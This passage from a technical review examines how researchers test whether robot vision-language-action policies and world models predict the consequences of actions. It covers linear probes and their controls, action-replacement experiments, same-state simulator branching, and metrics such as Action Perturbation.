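AdaPolicy's advantage grows with the horizon. At four steps on MetaWorld, the ordinary policy is slightly better, but at 48 steps on RoboTwin, AdaPolicy's error is just over half the ordinary policy's. AdaPolicy's error is also lower at 48 steps than at 32, possibly because a block's final position is easier to forecast than its position along the way.

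These numbers are more trustworthy because Yang and colleagues kept whole episodes out of the probes' training, removed stretches in which the object didn't move, and fitted the probes with three random seeds. They also gave the action head pure noise instead of a partly denoised chunk, because a chunk made from the recorded actions would have leaked the robot's next movements to the probe.

That last precaution also means that no particular action informed the evolved state, so the probes measure a forecast from the scene. Results from the condition state support this reading. On RoboTwin, probes on the condition state had an average error of 16.38 pixels for the ordinary policy and 10.20 for AdaPolicy, a gap of 6.18. On the evolved state the gap was 6.31, so nearly all of AdaPolicy's advantage exists before the action head has run. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the evolved state is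 easier to decode than the condition state in AdaPolicy, while the two are close in the ordinary policy, but the improvements are similar, at 0.75 pixels for AdaPolicy and 0.62 for the ordinary policy.

One of their experiments did vary the action. They fed candidate chunks of eight actions into the frozen action head and preferred those whose evolved state was closest to that of a goal image. With this method, AdaPolicy came within 2 cm of a target in 12.8% of attempts, against 6.0% for the ordinary policy, and within 5 cm in 29.5%, against 17.8%. The method can only help if the evolved state responds somewhat usefully to the supplied actions. But most attempts failed, and without a score for randomly chosen actions it is hard to tell how much either policy contributed.

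### Controls for a convincing probe

A network computes its activity from its inputs, so the activity cannot contain more information about the future than the inputs do. A probe on the activity can beat one on the inputs only if the activity holds the information in a form that is easier for the probe to use, or if the tester discarded part of the input. Both could be true in the OpenVLA study. The baseline received an average over patches, whereas attention had already moved information between patches by layer 7. A stronger baseline for the current observation would keep the patches separate and add the instruction and any joint readings.

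Molinari and colleagues also selected the scores in a way that put the baseline at a disadvantage. They reported the best result from several layers and probe types, and some of those probes received both the embedding and the activity. The probe had both in 12 of the 16 best results, including every result at 10 and 30 steps. Such a probe has twice as many inputs as the baseline, and picking the best of more candidates makes a high score by chance more likely.

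On the arm, as on the rail, a probe could succeed just by recovering the command from the hidden states, so a separate baseline should predict the change from the action alone. A baseline that also uses the current observation is harder to beat, and the tester can fit it with the same kind of probe.

Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from random mixing of the inputs, which can help a linear probe, as in the block example. Running it on a copy with the original vision-language pretraining but no robot training shows what the robot data added. The early OpenVLA checkpoint cannot replace either copy, even partially, because it had already had some robot training.

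A control task tests whether the probe can also learn arbitrary targets in place of the real ones. If it can, its success on the real targets may reflect its own capacity. Shuffling the labels of individual frames mainly tests for memorisation, since a probe can't predict random labels on new frames. A more demanding version assigns an arbitrary number to each type of scene and uses the same number in the training and test data, so a probe can generalise by recognising the scene.

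Training and test data need to come from different episodes because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. With a random split by frame, most test frames have a near-duplicate in the training data. Overlapping targets make this worse, because at a horizon of 30 steps, the changes measured from two successive frames share 29 of those steps. Molinari and colleagues describe their split as "chronological", with 70% of the data used for training, but don't specify whether it keeps whole episodes together.

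Slow drift is harder to remove. If part of a network's activity rises steadily through each episode while the arm speeds up towards a plate, the two will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Holding out whole episodes doesn't help if every episode follows the same course. Shuffling the targets doesn't help either, because it destroys the drift along with any real relationship, which makes almost any drifting signal look significant. Molinari and colleagues shuffled the targets 100 times for each of the 123 probes that scored above zero, and every probe passed. This would rule out a chance match if the samples were independent, but successive robot frames are not.

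To correct for drift, a tester can give a baseline probe only the elapsed time, or pair the activity from one episode with the changes at the same point in another episode of the same task. Any score the probe still gets from mismatched episodes comes from the usual course of the task rather than the particular scene.

*MotionMEM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these controls to a related question, whether $\pi_{0.5}$ uses an added memory of past motion when the robot has to retrace a route it was shown. Probes were trained to predict which of four moves came next, using 200 new episodes, and were always tested on episodes outside the training set. They reached 26% accuracy from elapsed time alone, which is about the same as guessing, 38% from activity that had no access to the memory, and 67% from what the action tokens read from the memory.

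In another task, a cube passed a target repeatedly and the robot had to count the passes. Fu and colleagues compared moments one cycle apart, when the camera images were almost identical. Probes got both moments of a pair right in 89 to 96% of cases, compared with 54 to 68% for a policy that remembered only sampled frames. Matching the images rules out the current observation as an explanation much more thoroughly than a baseline can. However, these probes decode the next move and the number of past events, not a prediction of how a movement will change the sensor readings.

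### Physical state and task progress in different VLAs

Knowing how well a probe can recover a scene and an action separately helps when testing whether a network combines them into a prediction. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for both in OpenVLA, $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and $\pi_{0.5}$. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST generate actions as tokens, while $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ produce a chunk of actions by denoising. The probes used hidden states from the vision-language part of each network, averaged over positions, before the network had generated any action.

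The present state was easy to recover, with $R^2$ from 0.81 to 1.00 for the gripper's position and from 0.53 to 0.99 for its orientation. Scores for the upcoming action were much lower. They were also about a third lower on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots, than on LIBERO, while the scores for the state hardly changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that the simulated demonstrations follow a more rigid rule from state to action and that real action recordings contain more noise. Noise lowers the best possible score for any probe, as in the rail example, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the networks encode their actions less clearly.

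In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Buurmeijer and colleagues make a stronger claim about architecture than in the fuller version of the paper. The abstract describes features relevant to action as poorly separable in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in $\pi_{0.5}$. In the fuller version, they find usable information in both kinds of network, and a larger gap between simulated and real data than between architectures. The remaining differences are hard to attribute to architecture because they tested OpenVLA on a different collection of recordings from the other three models, with one image and no joint readings as input. They also used single-step actions for OpenVLA and averages over a chunk for the others.

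Training can matter as much as architecture. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, looked for task progress, which they defined as the fraction of an episode still remaining:

$$\tau_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T},$$

where $T$ is the episode's length. They compared PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which $\pi_{0.5}$ is built, with $\pi_{0.5}$ before and after further training on their benchmark, and with a trained $\pi_0$. A linear probe could recover progress from all four. The three robot policies did much better than PaliGemma and about as well as one another, which suggests that large-scale robot training strengthened a signal that was already present.

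In the further-trained $\pi_{0.5}$, a probe on the first layer of the language model reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 on held-out episodes. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained larger probes on shuffled labels, which did far worse than probes trained on the true labels, so capacity alone doesn't explain the result. But when they changed the object named in the instruction, the first-layer probe's output barely changed. It was tracking how far the scene had advanced along its usual course, regardless of the instruction. They then retrained a probe at layer 10 with altered instructions labelled as zero progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but its $R^2$ on ordinary episodes was only 0.33.

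The label is elapsed time divided by total time, so a good score could reflect the passage of time rather than progress on the task, as Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge. A similar concern applies to the OpenVLA results, because episodes of the same task tend to go through the same stages. If a network encodes the current stage, that is enough to predict fairly well how the image will change over the next 30 steps, even without information about what any particular command does.

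A progress signal can still help detect disturbed runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the decoded progress with the progress expected from elapsed time and raised an alarm when a run fell behind. They tested the alarm on kinds of image disturbance that rival detectors hadn't been trained on. It scored 0.960 at separating disturbed from normal runs, compared with 0.894 for the best rival, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

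### Giving the action to the probe

Jeong and colleagues came closer to testing for a forward model, because they did vary the action. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on a task of placing two mugs on plates and saved simulator states during the runs. They restored 404 of these states and, from each one, executed the policy's own action chunk and 31 smooth variations on it. They then trained probes to predict how far each mug would move, and tested them on held-out episodes.

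A probe that received only the network's activity, and so gave the same answer for all 32 chunks, scored 0.66 to 0.91 on the mugs' movements. The variations were evidently close enough to the policy's own chunk for a forecast that ignored their differences to do well. An additive probe, which also received a summary of the chunk but gave it the same effect in every state, scored 0.80 to 0.95. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the activity by the summary so a chunk's effect can depend on the state, scored 0.90 to 0.98. For the gripper's movement, the additive and bilinear probes did equally well, scoring 0.98 or above. This matches the earlier contrast between the rail and the block.

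Jeong and colleagues conclude that the network's activity encodes what an action will do to the objects. However, they gave the 32 chunks only to the probe, so the network's activity was the same for all of them. That activity might encode only the present scene, including whether a mug is in the gripper. A bilinear probe can multiply that information by the commanded movement and get roughly the right answer, since a held mug moves with the gripper and a mug on the table usually stays put. In that case, training the probe on thousands of simulated outcomes would have produced the forward model.

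Their comparisons don't include an untrained network or the input embeddings. Either would help to settle this, and both could be tested on the same 404 states and 32 chunks. A bilinear probe fitted to the simulator's record of the gripper and mug positions would help even more, because those positions contain no prediction. If that probe also scored above 0.9, the result for OpenVLA-OFT would show only that the network encodes where things are.

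## Replacing the action and seeing whether the prediction changes

In action replacement, the tester gives the alternative action to the network itself, not just to a probe. The tester keeps the image, the instruction and the body readings fixed, swaps one action for another, and measures how much the predicted future changes. The change would be zero if the prediction were an on-policy forecast.

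*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, lists sensitivity to interventions among four capabilities that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor. Developers do not always test for this sensitivity. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a world-action model, argues that such a model must represent several action branches from the same state, but leaves validating those branches to future work.

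The test is simplest when a network takes an action as input and predicts the future, as stand-alone predictors and jointly designed WAMs do. The prediction is usually a list of features with no natural unit, so a raw distance of 0.3 between the predictions for the original and replacement actions can't be interpreted by itself. Testers either divide the distance by a reference value or measure how much replacing the action increases the prediction's error against the recorded future.

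### Choosing the substitute

The most common substitute is a shuffled action, which is taken from another recording. A robot did execute it, but it may make no sense in the new scene. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) compares three substitutes on 240 clips of simulated tabletop tasks. Prediction error rose by 248% with an action from another task, 190% with one from a different episode of the same task, and 181% with zeros. The increase with same-task actions shows that the prediction depends on more than which task the robot is doing.

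However, WALA's "latent actions" are codes for how the scene changes, not motor commands. The policy learns to produce them by matching a video model's summary of the change, and a decoder then predicts changes from the code and the current image. Swapping the code gives the decoder a different description of the future, so its prediction can change to match even if the policy has not learned what its motor commands do.

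Replacing the action with zeros or an average is easy, but the result can be hard to interpret. *ActSWM* (2026), on world models for games, contrasts the recorded actions with an all-zero sequence. For a robot that takes target positions as commands, zero could mean a large movement to some fixed posture.

A small change to the action keeps the input similar to the training data, but the correct change in the prediction may be too small to detect. *LiLa-WAM* (2026) reports that extra random noise in the action chunk barely changed a WAM's predicted image features, whereas a chunk from another trajectory lowered their cosine similarity to the original prediction to about 0.85. The weak response to noise may be correct, since jitter that averages out over 32 steps leaves the arm in nearly the same place. Or the model may be insensitive to small differences between actions.

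Reversing the action is useful because the tester knows roughly what should happen, at least to the arm. If a command to move right becomes a command to move left, the predicted gripper should end up on the other side. Testing several substitute actions per state, as Nam and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on one odd choice.

Only the action should change, whichever substitute is used. *EA-WM* (2026) shows a video model producing a clearly different robot movement from the same first frame, but the test replaced the written instruction along with the action trajectory. The new instruction alone might have produced the difference.

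### Magic-W0

*Magic-W0* (2026) describes a world-action model from Magiclab Robotics. The model denoises a chunk of 50 actions and, in the same pass, outputs features for the scene's current 3D geometry, its 3D motion over the chunk, and "future semantics", an encoding of what the cameras will show at the end of the chunk. The parts that produce these features exchange information with the action expert at six depths in the network, so an action can influence the predictions.

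The team used six batches of four observations. For each observation they kept the images, instruction, joint readings and noise level, and substituted the noisy chunk $x_j$ of another observation in the batch for the original $x_i$. They measured the response of each output $Z$ as

$$D = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert Z_i(x_i) - Z_i(x_j)\rVert}{\text{average of } \lVert Z_i(x_i) - Z_j(x_j)\rVert}.$$

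The numerator is how far the output moves when only the action changes. The denominator is the typical distance between the outputs for two different observations, each with its own action. A value of 1 would mean that changing only the action moves the output as far as changing the whole input typically does.

| Output | Response with least noise in the chunk | With most noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
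| Future semantics | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 3D motion | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Present geometry | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The columns cover chunks that are less than 20% noise and chunks that are at least 80% noise. The decline makes sense because a chunk that is mostly noise contains little of the action. The swap also raised the error of the predicted future semantics, measured against the recorded future, by 73.5% with the least noise but by only 8.0% with the most, where the spread across batches included zero. The team concluded that the model uses the action to form its predictions, not just the scene and instruction.

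The results support that conclusion, but the geometry output's response makes the sizes of the changes harder to interpret. This output is trained to match the scene before the action, which doesn't depend on what the robot does next, so a correct output would not change. It changed by 0.26, probably because it shares hidden states with the motion output. Some of the change in the other two outputs may also come from shared hidden states, and subtracting 0.26 wouldn't remove that part because each output has its own scale.

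Without any swap, the model's error rose from 0.0741 with the least noise to 0.0828 with the most, an increase of about 12%. The model could therefore predict the future semantics almost as well when it had hardly any information about the action. Similarly, the driving network that Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo tested gained little from the right action but did much worse when given a wrong one.

In another experiment, the team kept the inputs the same and cut connections inside the network. The error in the predicted future semantics rose by 60.8% when the semantic part no longer received information from the 3D part, and by 95.3% when they cut all the connections between the action, 3D and semantic parts. Cutting the links from the action part to either of the other two also raised the error, which suggests that action information reaches the prediction both directly and through the 3D part.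 But training never included cuts to these particular links, so some of the increase may come from the unfamiliar condition.

The team never executed the substitute action chunks, so their test shows that the predictions change when the action changes, but not how much they should have changed.

### When different actions produce the same image

Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, measured both in a small simulator of a soft two-dimensional disc or bar made of particles. An action specifies a force and where to apply it. The network's input is a 64-by-64-pixel grid of the material's density and velocity, so it is closer to a physical map than to a camera picture. An encoder compresses the grid into 128 numbers, and a predictor uses these and the action to predict the encoding of the next grid.

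Subramanian used same-state branching to produce 3,000 pairs of one-step futures. In each pair, one future followed the recorded command and the other followed a command from a different episode. In 41.5% of the pairs, the two images were identical in every pixel, even though the particles had moved differently. The typical difference in position was less than a thousandth of a pixel. The simulator damps motion heavily, and the images round positions to whole pixels and store velocities at only 256 levels.

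In those 1,246 pairs, both actions lead to the same next image, so a perfect predictor's output would not change when the actions are swapped. A tester who looked only at the predictor would count each pair as a failure to use the action.

Subramanian tried other substitutes as well. The displacements here are medians, in thousandths of a pixel.

| Substitute | Difference in particle position | Identical image pairs |
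| --- | --- | --- |
| Command from another episode | 0.75 | 41.5% |
| Average command | 0.50 | 57.9% |
| Force reversed | 0.99 | 52.0% |
| Force turned by 90 degrees | 0.70 | 54.6% |
| Force increased by half | 0.25 | 40.4% |
| Force applied at a shifted point | 0.29 | 47.3% |

Reversing the force moved the particles four times as far as increasing it by half did, but it left more of the images identical. The size of a physical effect therefore does not reliably predict whether it will be visible, so a tester has to check visibility for each substitute action.

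To give the predictor a fair test, Subramanian then took the third of the visible pairs with the largest image differences, 579 in all, and compared how far the prediction moved with how far the encoding of the real future moved:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat z(a) - \hat z(a')\rVert^2}{\lVert z(a) - z(a')\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\hat z$ is the predicted encoding and $z$ is the encoding of the real next image, for the recorded action $a$ and the substitute $a'$. The median ratio was 0.0051 for one training run and 0.0217 for another that differed only in its random seed. These are ratios of squared distances, so the prediction moved about 7% as far as it should have in the first run and about 15% in the second.

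To check whether the predictor responded weakly to everything, Subramanian kept the action fixed and shifted the encoded state in a random direction, by the same distance that the swap had shifted the real future's encoding. The squared distance that the prediction moved was 190 and 53 times as large as for the action swap, which means it moved about 14 and 7 times as far. These figures are close to 196 and 46, the reciprocals of the earlier squared-distance ratios, which suggests that the predictor passed the shift on at roughly full size. It barely responded to the action even though it responded normally to the state.

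Training penalized the predictor very little for ignoring the action. Even in the clearly visible cases, swapping the action typically changed the real future's encoding by a mean squared difference of about 0.0004 in one run and 0.0001 in the other. The predictor's ordinary one-step error on the same measure was about 0.07. Subramanian also trained four pairs of networks, each pair having one network with the action as an input and one without. Over ten steps, the network without the action had the lower error in two of the four pairs.

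The experiment used one short-horizon, two-dimensional world with no hard contact, and a network with fewer than a million trainable parameters. Only two training runs went through the full comparison. The weak response to replaced actions may not carry over to large robot models, and Magic-W0's predictions clearly change when the action is replaced.

The need to measure visibility also applies here. A gripper that squeezes a rigid mug harder may leave the camera image unchanged, and an arm can hide the cup it is pushing. Before attributing an unchanged prediction to a fault in the model, the tester should check that the substitute action changed the physical outcome, that the change appeared in the image, and that the encoding preserved it. These checks require same-state branching, and therefore a simulator. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) acknowledges the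 same restriction for its measure of action sensitivity.

### Policies with no separate predictor

Action-only policies such as OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ do not output a predicted future, so a tester has no prediction to compare after swapping the action. A probe for the cup's future position could provide one, and the tester would compare the probe's output for the original action with its output for the substitute. No published study appears to have done this with an action-only policy.

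Some work comes close to this test. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reports that using a probe for likely success to choose among action sequences proposed by $\pi_{0.5}$ raised the success rate on a plate-pushing task from 26.7% to 44.3%. But the selection relied on a simulator to evaluate the candidates, so the network did not have to predict their consequences. In *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a predictor to $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ that takes the policy's features and a candidate action sequence and predicts what the features will be afterwards. They trained this predictor on recorded outcomes, with an extra loss that rewards it for distinguishing between actions, so its response to a swap is not evidence of what the original policy had learned. Yang and colleagues fed different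 action chunks into AdaPolicy but didn't compare a probe's forecasts before and after a swap.

There are three places where a tester could put the substitute.

In OpenVLA, she can overwrite action tokens the network has already generated and read its activity at later positions. But the network is still computing the rest of the action at those positions. If she replaces a sideways movement with an upward one, the activity may change because the remaining numbers should be different, even if the network predicts nothing about the cup. She could avoid this by supplying all seven tokens and reading the activity after the last one. The network has no action left to compute by then, though, so representing the outcome there would have done little to reduce its training loss.

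In $\pi_{0.5}$ or GR00T, she can replace the noisy chunk inside the action expert. Magic-W0's results suggest doing this late in the denoising, when the chunk contains little noise. She should mix the substitute with the same noise as the original and read the activity in the same pass as the replacement, because later passes may move the chunk back towards what the policy would have done. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) records a policy's inputs each time the policy plans a new chunk, then reruns the planning with the images, robot state, history and starting noise fixed, and reads the activity at the action positions after each layer and denoising step. It swaps instructions, but she could use the same set-up to swap actions.

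The last place to replace the action is the record of past actions, in policies that keep one. OpenVLA doesn't, and $\pi_{0.5}$ needs an added memory. Fu and colleagues replaced the contents of such a memory with those from a recording of the same scene in which a cube moved at a different speed, while the stored images still showed the true speed. They calculated in advance how many steps earlier or later the robot should act if it took its timing from the memory. This makes the test stricter, because a response of the wrong size counts against the hypothesis. However, they measured behaviour, so testing prediction would require adding a probe.

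Where a policy receives its history may also matter. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) finds that a short history of body readings works most reliably when it enters on the action side of the network, whereas a single current reading works best on the vision-language side. Replacing past commands creates a conflict, since the current image shows the results of the commands the robot actually executed. A change in the probe's output might be a response to that conflict.

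With the first two entry points, a change in the probe's output is not enough, because the activity near the action contains the action itself, and a linear probe could use it like the additive formula in the block example. To detect this, let $\hat y(s,a)$ be the probe's prediction of how far the block will move in scene $s$ after action $a$. The tester makes the same swap, from a short movement $a$ to a long one $a'$, with the block near and with it far away, and subtracts:

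$$C = [\hat y(\text{near},a') - \hat y(\text{near},a)] - [\hat y(\text{far},a') - \hat y(\text{far},a)].$$

$C$ is 1 for a forward model, and 0 for both the additive formula and an on-policy forecast. If a linear probe's $C$ is close to 1 on the trained network and much lower on an untrained copy, the network has learned to combine the action with the block's position. The probe's training data should include varied actions in similar scenes, because otherwise its predictions for the substituted actions would be extrapolations.

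### A prediction can change in the wrong direction

Suppose a tester replaces a push to the right with a push to the left. One network's predicted cup position shifts three centimetres to the left, and another's shifts three centimetres towards the camera. Both networks get the same sensitivity score.

Measuring the rise in error against the recorded future helps a little, because it shows that the prediction is better with the right action than with a wrong one, but it doesn't show that the right action improves the prediction. In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026), for example, predictors forecast the encoding of a future image, and the tester ranked candidate images by how close they came to the forecast. The score is the true image's average rank, so lower is better.

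| Task | Predictor without actions | With the right actions | With shuffled actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALOHA (robot) | 186.2 | 97.7 | 635.8 |
| LIBERO-10 (robot) | 80.9 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| Push-T (robot) | 179.9 | 349.9 | 547.7 |
| iPhyRE (physics simulation) | 172.6 | 31.3 | 173.9 |

On Push-T, shuffling the actions made the rank much worse, so the predictor clearly depended on them. But even with the right actions, its average rank was almost twice that of the predictor that received none, though it put the true image in the top ten slightly more often (9.3% of cases against 7.9%). On LIBERO-10, the predictor with shuffled actions still beat the one without actions, so most of the advantage of receiving actions didn't depend on having the right ones. This makes the paper's conclusion that shuffling confirms "causal use" of the actions less convincing there than on ALOHA or iPhyRE.

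Training can even make predictions sensitive to action changes that don't affect the outcome. The extra loss that Kim and colleagues used penalizes the model unless the executed actions give a prediction closer to the real future, by a fixed margin, than alternative actions do. If an alternative would have led to the same future, the loss still pushes the two predictions apart. In Subramanian's simulator, that would have been a mistake for 41.5% of the one-step pairs.

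Subramanian notes that the ratios in the simulator study compare only the sizes of the responses, and suggests also comparing the direction the prediction moves with the direction the encoding of the real future moves. This comparison requires knowing the real outcome of each alternative action.

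## Checking predicted effects against the real outcomes of alternative actions

Same-state branching provides the real outcomes of alternative actions, which action replacement does not. The tester restores one simulator state several times, executes a different action each time, and compares each real outcome with what the network predicted for that action from the same observation. If the simulator is deterministic, any difference between the outcomes must come from the action, because every branch starts from the same state.

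An ordinary recording shows only what followed one action, so it cannot be used to check predictions about the alternatives. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) therefore uses the CARLA driving simulator to produce the video that a car would have recorded if it had driven differently.

Restoring a state exactly takes more than putting the objects back in place. For *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) also had to save the state of the random-number generator and details such as a stove's flames. In one simulator, repeated resets moved hinged or sliding furniture by up to 1.3 cm, so the team built a new environment for every branch. Replay results can also depend on the computer. Subramanian replayed all 2,000 episodes of the soft-body simulation and reproduced every pixel value, but an earlier replay on a Linux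 machine had not matched exactly. A tester can catch such problems by repeating the original action from the saved state and checking that the outcome is identical.

### The Action Perturbation metric

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey turned the comparison into a score in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* They execute a sequence of actions, restore the starting state, and execute the sequence again with a small nudge added to the first action. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two real outcomes and $\hat\Delta$ the difference between the two predicted ones. The Action Perturbation metric is

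$$AP = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

Suppose an object ends up at 100 mm without the nudge and at 110 mm with it, while a model predicts 130 mm and 134 mm. The model's position errors are 30 mm and 24 mm. Its predicted effect is 4 mm, and the true effect is 10 mm, so AP = |4 − 10| / 10 = 0.6. A model that predicts 100 mm and 104 mm has the same AP, because the subtraction removes any constant error in position.

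An exact forward model scores 0. An on-policy forecast doesn't respond to the nudge, so its predicted effect is 0 and it scores 1. A score above 1 means that the model's error is larger than if it had predicted no effect, either because it predicts an effect in the wrong direction or because it predicts one more than twice the true size. AP therefore penalises a prediction that a cup slides the wrong way, which a measure of sensitivity alone would not detect. Gaggar and colleagues average over many nudges by dividing the total error by the total true effect. This weights each nudge by the size of its true effect, so nudges that barely moved anything don't dominate the result.

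They applied the metric to TD-MPC2, a planning system with a component that predicts its next internal state from the current one and an action. They retrained only this component of the released network, using 100,000 steps from one of three sources: a uniform grid covering the robot's workspace, an expert's successful runs, or expert runs with random noise added to the actions. They tested 34,400 nudges in each of two simulated tasks, pushing a cube to a goal (Push) and inserting a peg into a box (Peg). The table gives results five steps after the nudge.

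| Training data | Push, state error | Push, AP | Peg, state error | Peg, AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform grid | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |
| Expert runs | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Expert runs with noise | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |

The contrast between state error and AP is clearest on Peg one step after the nudge. The models trained on expert runs with and without noise both had a state error of 0.025, but AP was 0.65 for the model trained with noise and 0.89 for the one trained without it. By the fifth step, the model trained without noise predicted the effects of nudges worse than a model that ignored the nudges would have.

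On Push, noise improved AP at three to five steps but worsened it at one step, where the noise-trained model scored 1.31 against 0.76 for the model trained on plain expert data, possibly because it overpredicted the effects of small nudges. The uniform grid did worst on both tasks. Gaggar and colleagues suggest that 100,000 steps were too few to cover the whole workspace well.

Some of the error in these scores also comes from the linear probe that converts TD-MPC2's 512-number internal state into the positions of the gripper and object and the gripper's opening. To estimate how much, Gaggar and colleagues applied the probe to encodings of the real images after each action, which contain no prediction error. This gave an AP of 0.58 on Push at one step, so the probe could account for most of the expert-trained model's 0.76. They treat this probe-only score as the lowest achievable, but it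 is better treated as a rough guide. Two steps after the smallest nudges, the expert-trained model scored 0.41, which is below the probe-only score of 0.44.

The reported AP combines the robot's own movement with the object's, so a model could score fairly well by predicting where the gripper goes and nothing about the cube. The paper mentions reporting the two separately as a possible extension. Testing whether a policy predicts its effects on objects would require those separate scores.

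### Why expert data hide the effect of an action

Nam and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on an expert's runs can learn to make forecasts that ignore the action. Its state error stays low as long as the test runs resemble the expert's, and the failure shows up only when a nudge moves the action outside what the expert would have done.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, make this precise for small changes around a state. Let the outcome be

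$$y = u(s) + B a + \epsilon,$$

where $u(s)$ is what the state contributes, $B$ is the effect of the action and $\epsilon$ is what remains. Let $\zeta$ be the amount by which an action departs from what the expert usually does in that state. They show that what $N$ recorded steps reveal about $B$ along a direction $w$ depends on

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} (w^\top \zeta_t)^2.$$

If the expert never varies its action in that direction, every term in the sum is zero, however many recordings are added. Noise in the actions makes the sum grow. Branching is more direct, because taking actions $a$ and $a'$ from the same state and subtracting their outcomes removes $u(s)$ and leaves $B(a - a')$ plus some residual.

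Wu and colleagues used such pairs for training as well as testing. On three simulated control tasks, a model trained only on recorded behaviour predicted the effects of actions no better than a constant guess. After they added 1,000 or 2,000 branched pairs per task, the effects could be read from the model's predictions. In a separate world with hidden zones where actions had different effects, 1,024 pairs improved planning more than 1.2 million extra steps of ordinary behaviour did.

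They also point out a weakness of looking only at differences, which applies equally to AP. Suppose the goal is to leave a block at 100 mm. One push actually moves it to 95 mm and another to 110 mm, so the first is better. A model that places everything 20 mm too low predicts 75 mm and 90 mm. It gets the 15 mm difference right, so its AP is 0, but a planner using it would choose the second push. Testing whether predictions are good enough for planning therefore also requires the state error or a direct check of how the model ranks actions. *MA-WAM* (2026) reports such a check for a model that controls several agents at once. From each restored state, the simulator ran eight candidate actions for eight steps. The model ordered pairs of candidates correctly 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing.

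### Keeping the outcome and changing the action

The comparison can also run in reverse. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, borrowed the idea from experiments on self-tickling. They kept the current state and the recorded future fixed, varied the action given to the model, and measured how far each prediction fell from that future:

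$$E(a) = \lVert P(z_t, a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

Here $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ are the encodings of the present and the recorded future, and $P$ is the predictor. Wang and colleagues took 10,000 recorded steps from each of four simulated tasks and, for each step, moved the action a short distance in the direction that reduced $E$ fastest. In both models they tested, the altered action often had a lower error than the recorded action, even though the recorded action had produced that future. They then restored the simulator's state and executed 1,000 of these altered actions for each model, task and distance. On average, the outcomes differed from the recorded future, and larger changes to the action produced larger differences.

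Part of this result is unavoidable. Replaying the true action reproduces the recorded future exactly, so no other action can come closer. But a model with any error can give a wrong action a better score, even if it predicts perfectly how changing the action changes the outcome. Suppose a model always predicts a block's position 3 mm short. If the recorded push was 50 mm and moved the block 50 mm, the model predicts 47 mm for that push and 50 mm for a 53 mm push. The reversed test then picks the 53 mm push, even though the model's AP is 0. Wang and colleagues accept that leftover prediction error may explain the smallest changes, but note that in several cases many of the altered actions still had lower errors at the largest distance they tried.

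The reversed test can reveal a model that would mislead a planner, but it can't show that a model takes the action into account. An on-policy forecast has the same error for every action, so no wrong action can beat the true one and the forecast passes.

Measuring how far the best-scoring action is from the true one is more informative than only checking whether another action scored better. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) reports this distance for a single carrying movement. The sampled action with the lowest error was 1.0 cm from the true action for the paper's own model and 2.5 cm from it for the video model V-JEPA 2.1.

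Wang and colleagues' remedy, which gives the paper its name, applies the test during training. For each recorded step it finds a nearby action $\hat a$ with a lower error, and it adds a penalty whenever these alternatives beat the true actions on average over a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACA}} = \Big[\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\textstyle\sum \big(E(a_t) - E(\hat a_t)\big)\Big]_+.$$

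The bracket with the plus sign counts negative values as zero. Two actions can have equal errors without penalty, so training doesn't force the model to make different predictions for actions that lead to the same outcome, whereas Kim and colleagues' fixed margin could. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, the penalty alone wouldn't stop a model from ignoring actions altogether.

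With the penalty, both models planned better in every setting, and their chosen plans ended closer to the goals. On a strict version of a navigation task, one model's success rate rose from 82.0% to 95.8% when the planner could replan partway, and from 25.8% to 67.2% when it had to commit to a single plan. Most other gains were much smaller. On Push-T with replanning, the two models went from 81.4% to 84.4% and from 81.0% to 83.2%, with a spread of two to four points between planner runs. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance or tuning, because these averages come from one trained network per setting, and Wang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength and search distance for each task from 12 combinations.

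In a comparison using 5% of the training data, the penalty raised success on a strict block-moving task from 24.0% to 36.4% with searched alternative actions, but only to 25.6% with random nudges. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, random nudges provided more than half of the gain, raising success from 48.0% to 53.4%, compared with 56.8% for searched actions. Wang and colleagues also executed the misleading actions from restored states and added their real outcomes to the training data. This improved planning more than adding the outcomes of equally large random nudges from the same states.

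### Why one run per action misleads

AP compares positions a few steps after a nudge. A tester may care more about whether an action leads to success at the end of the task, but that also depends on everything the policy does afterwards.

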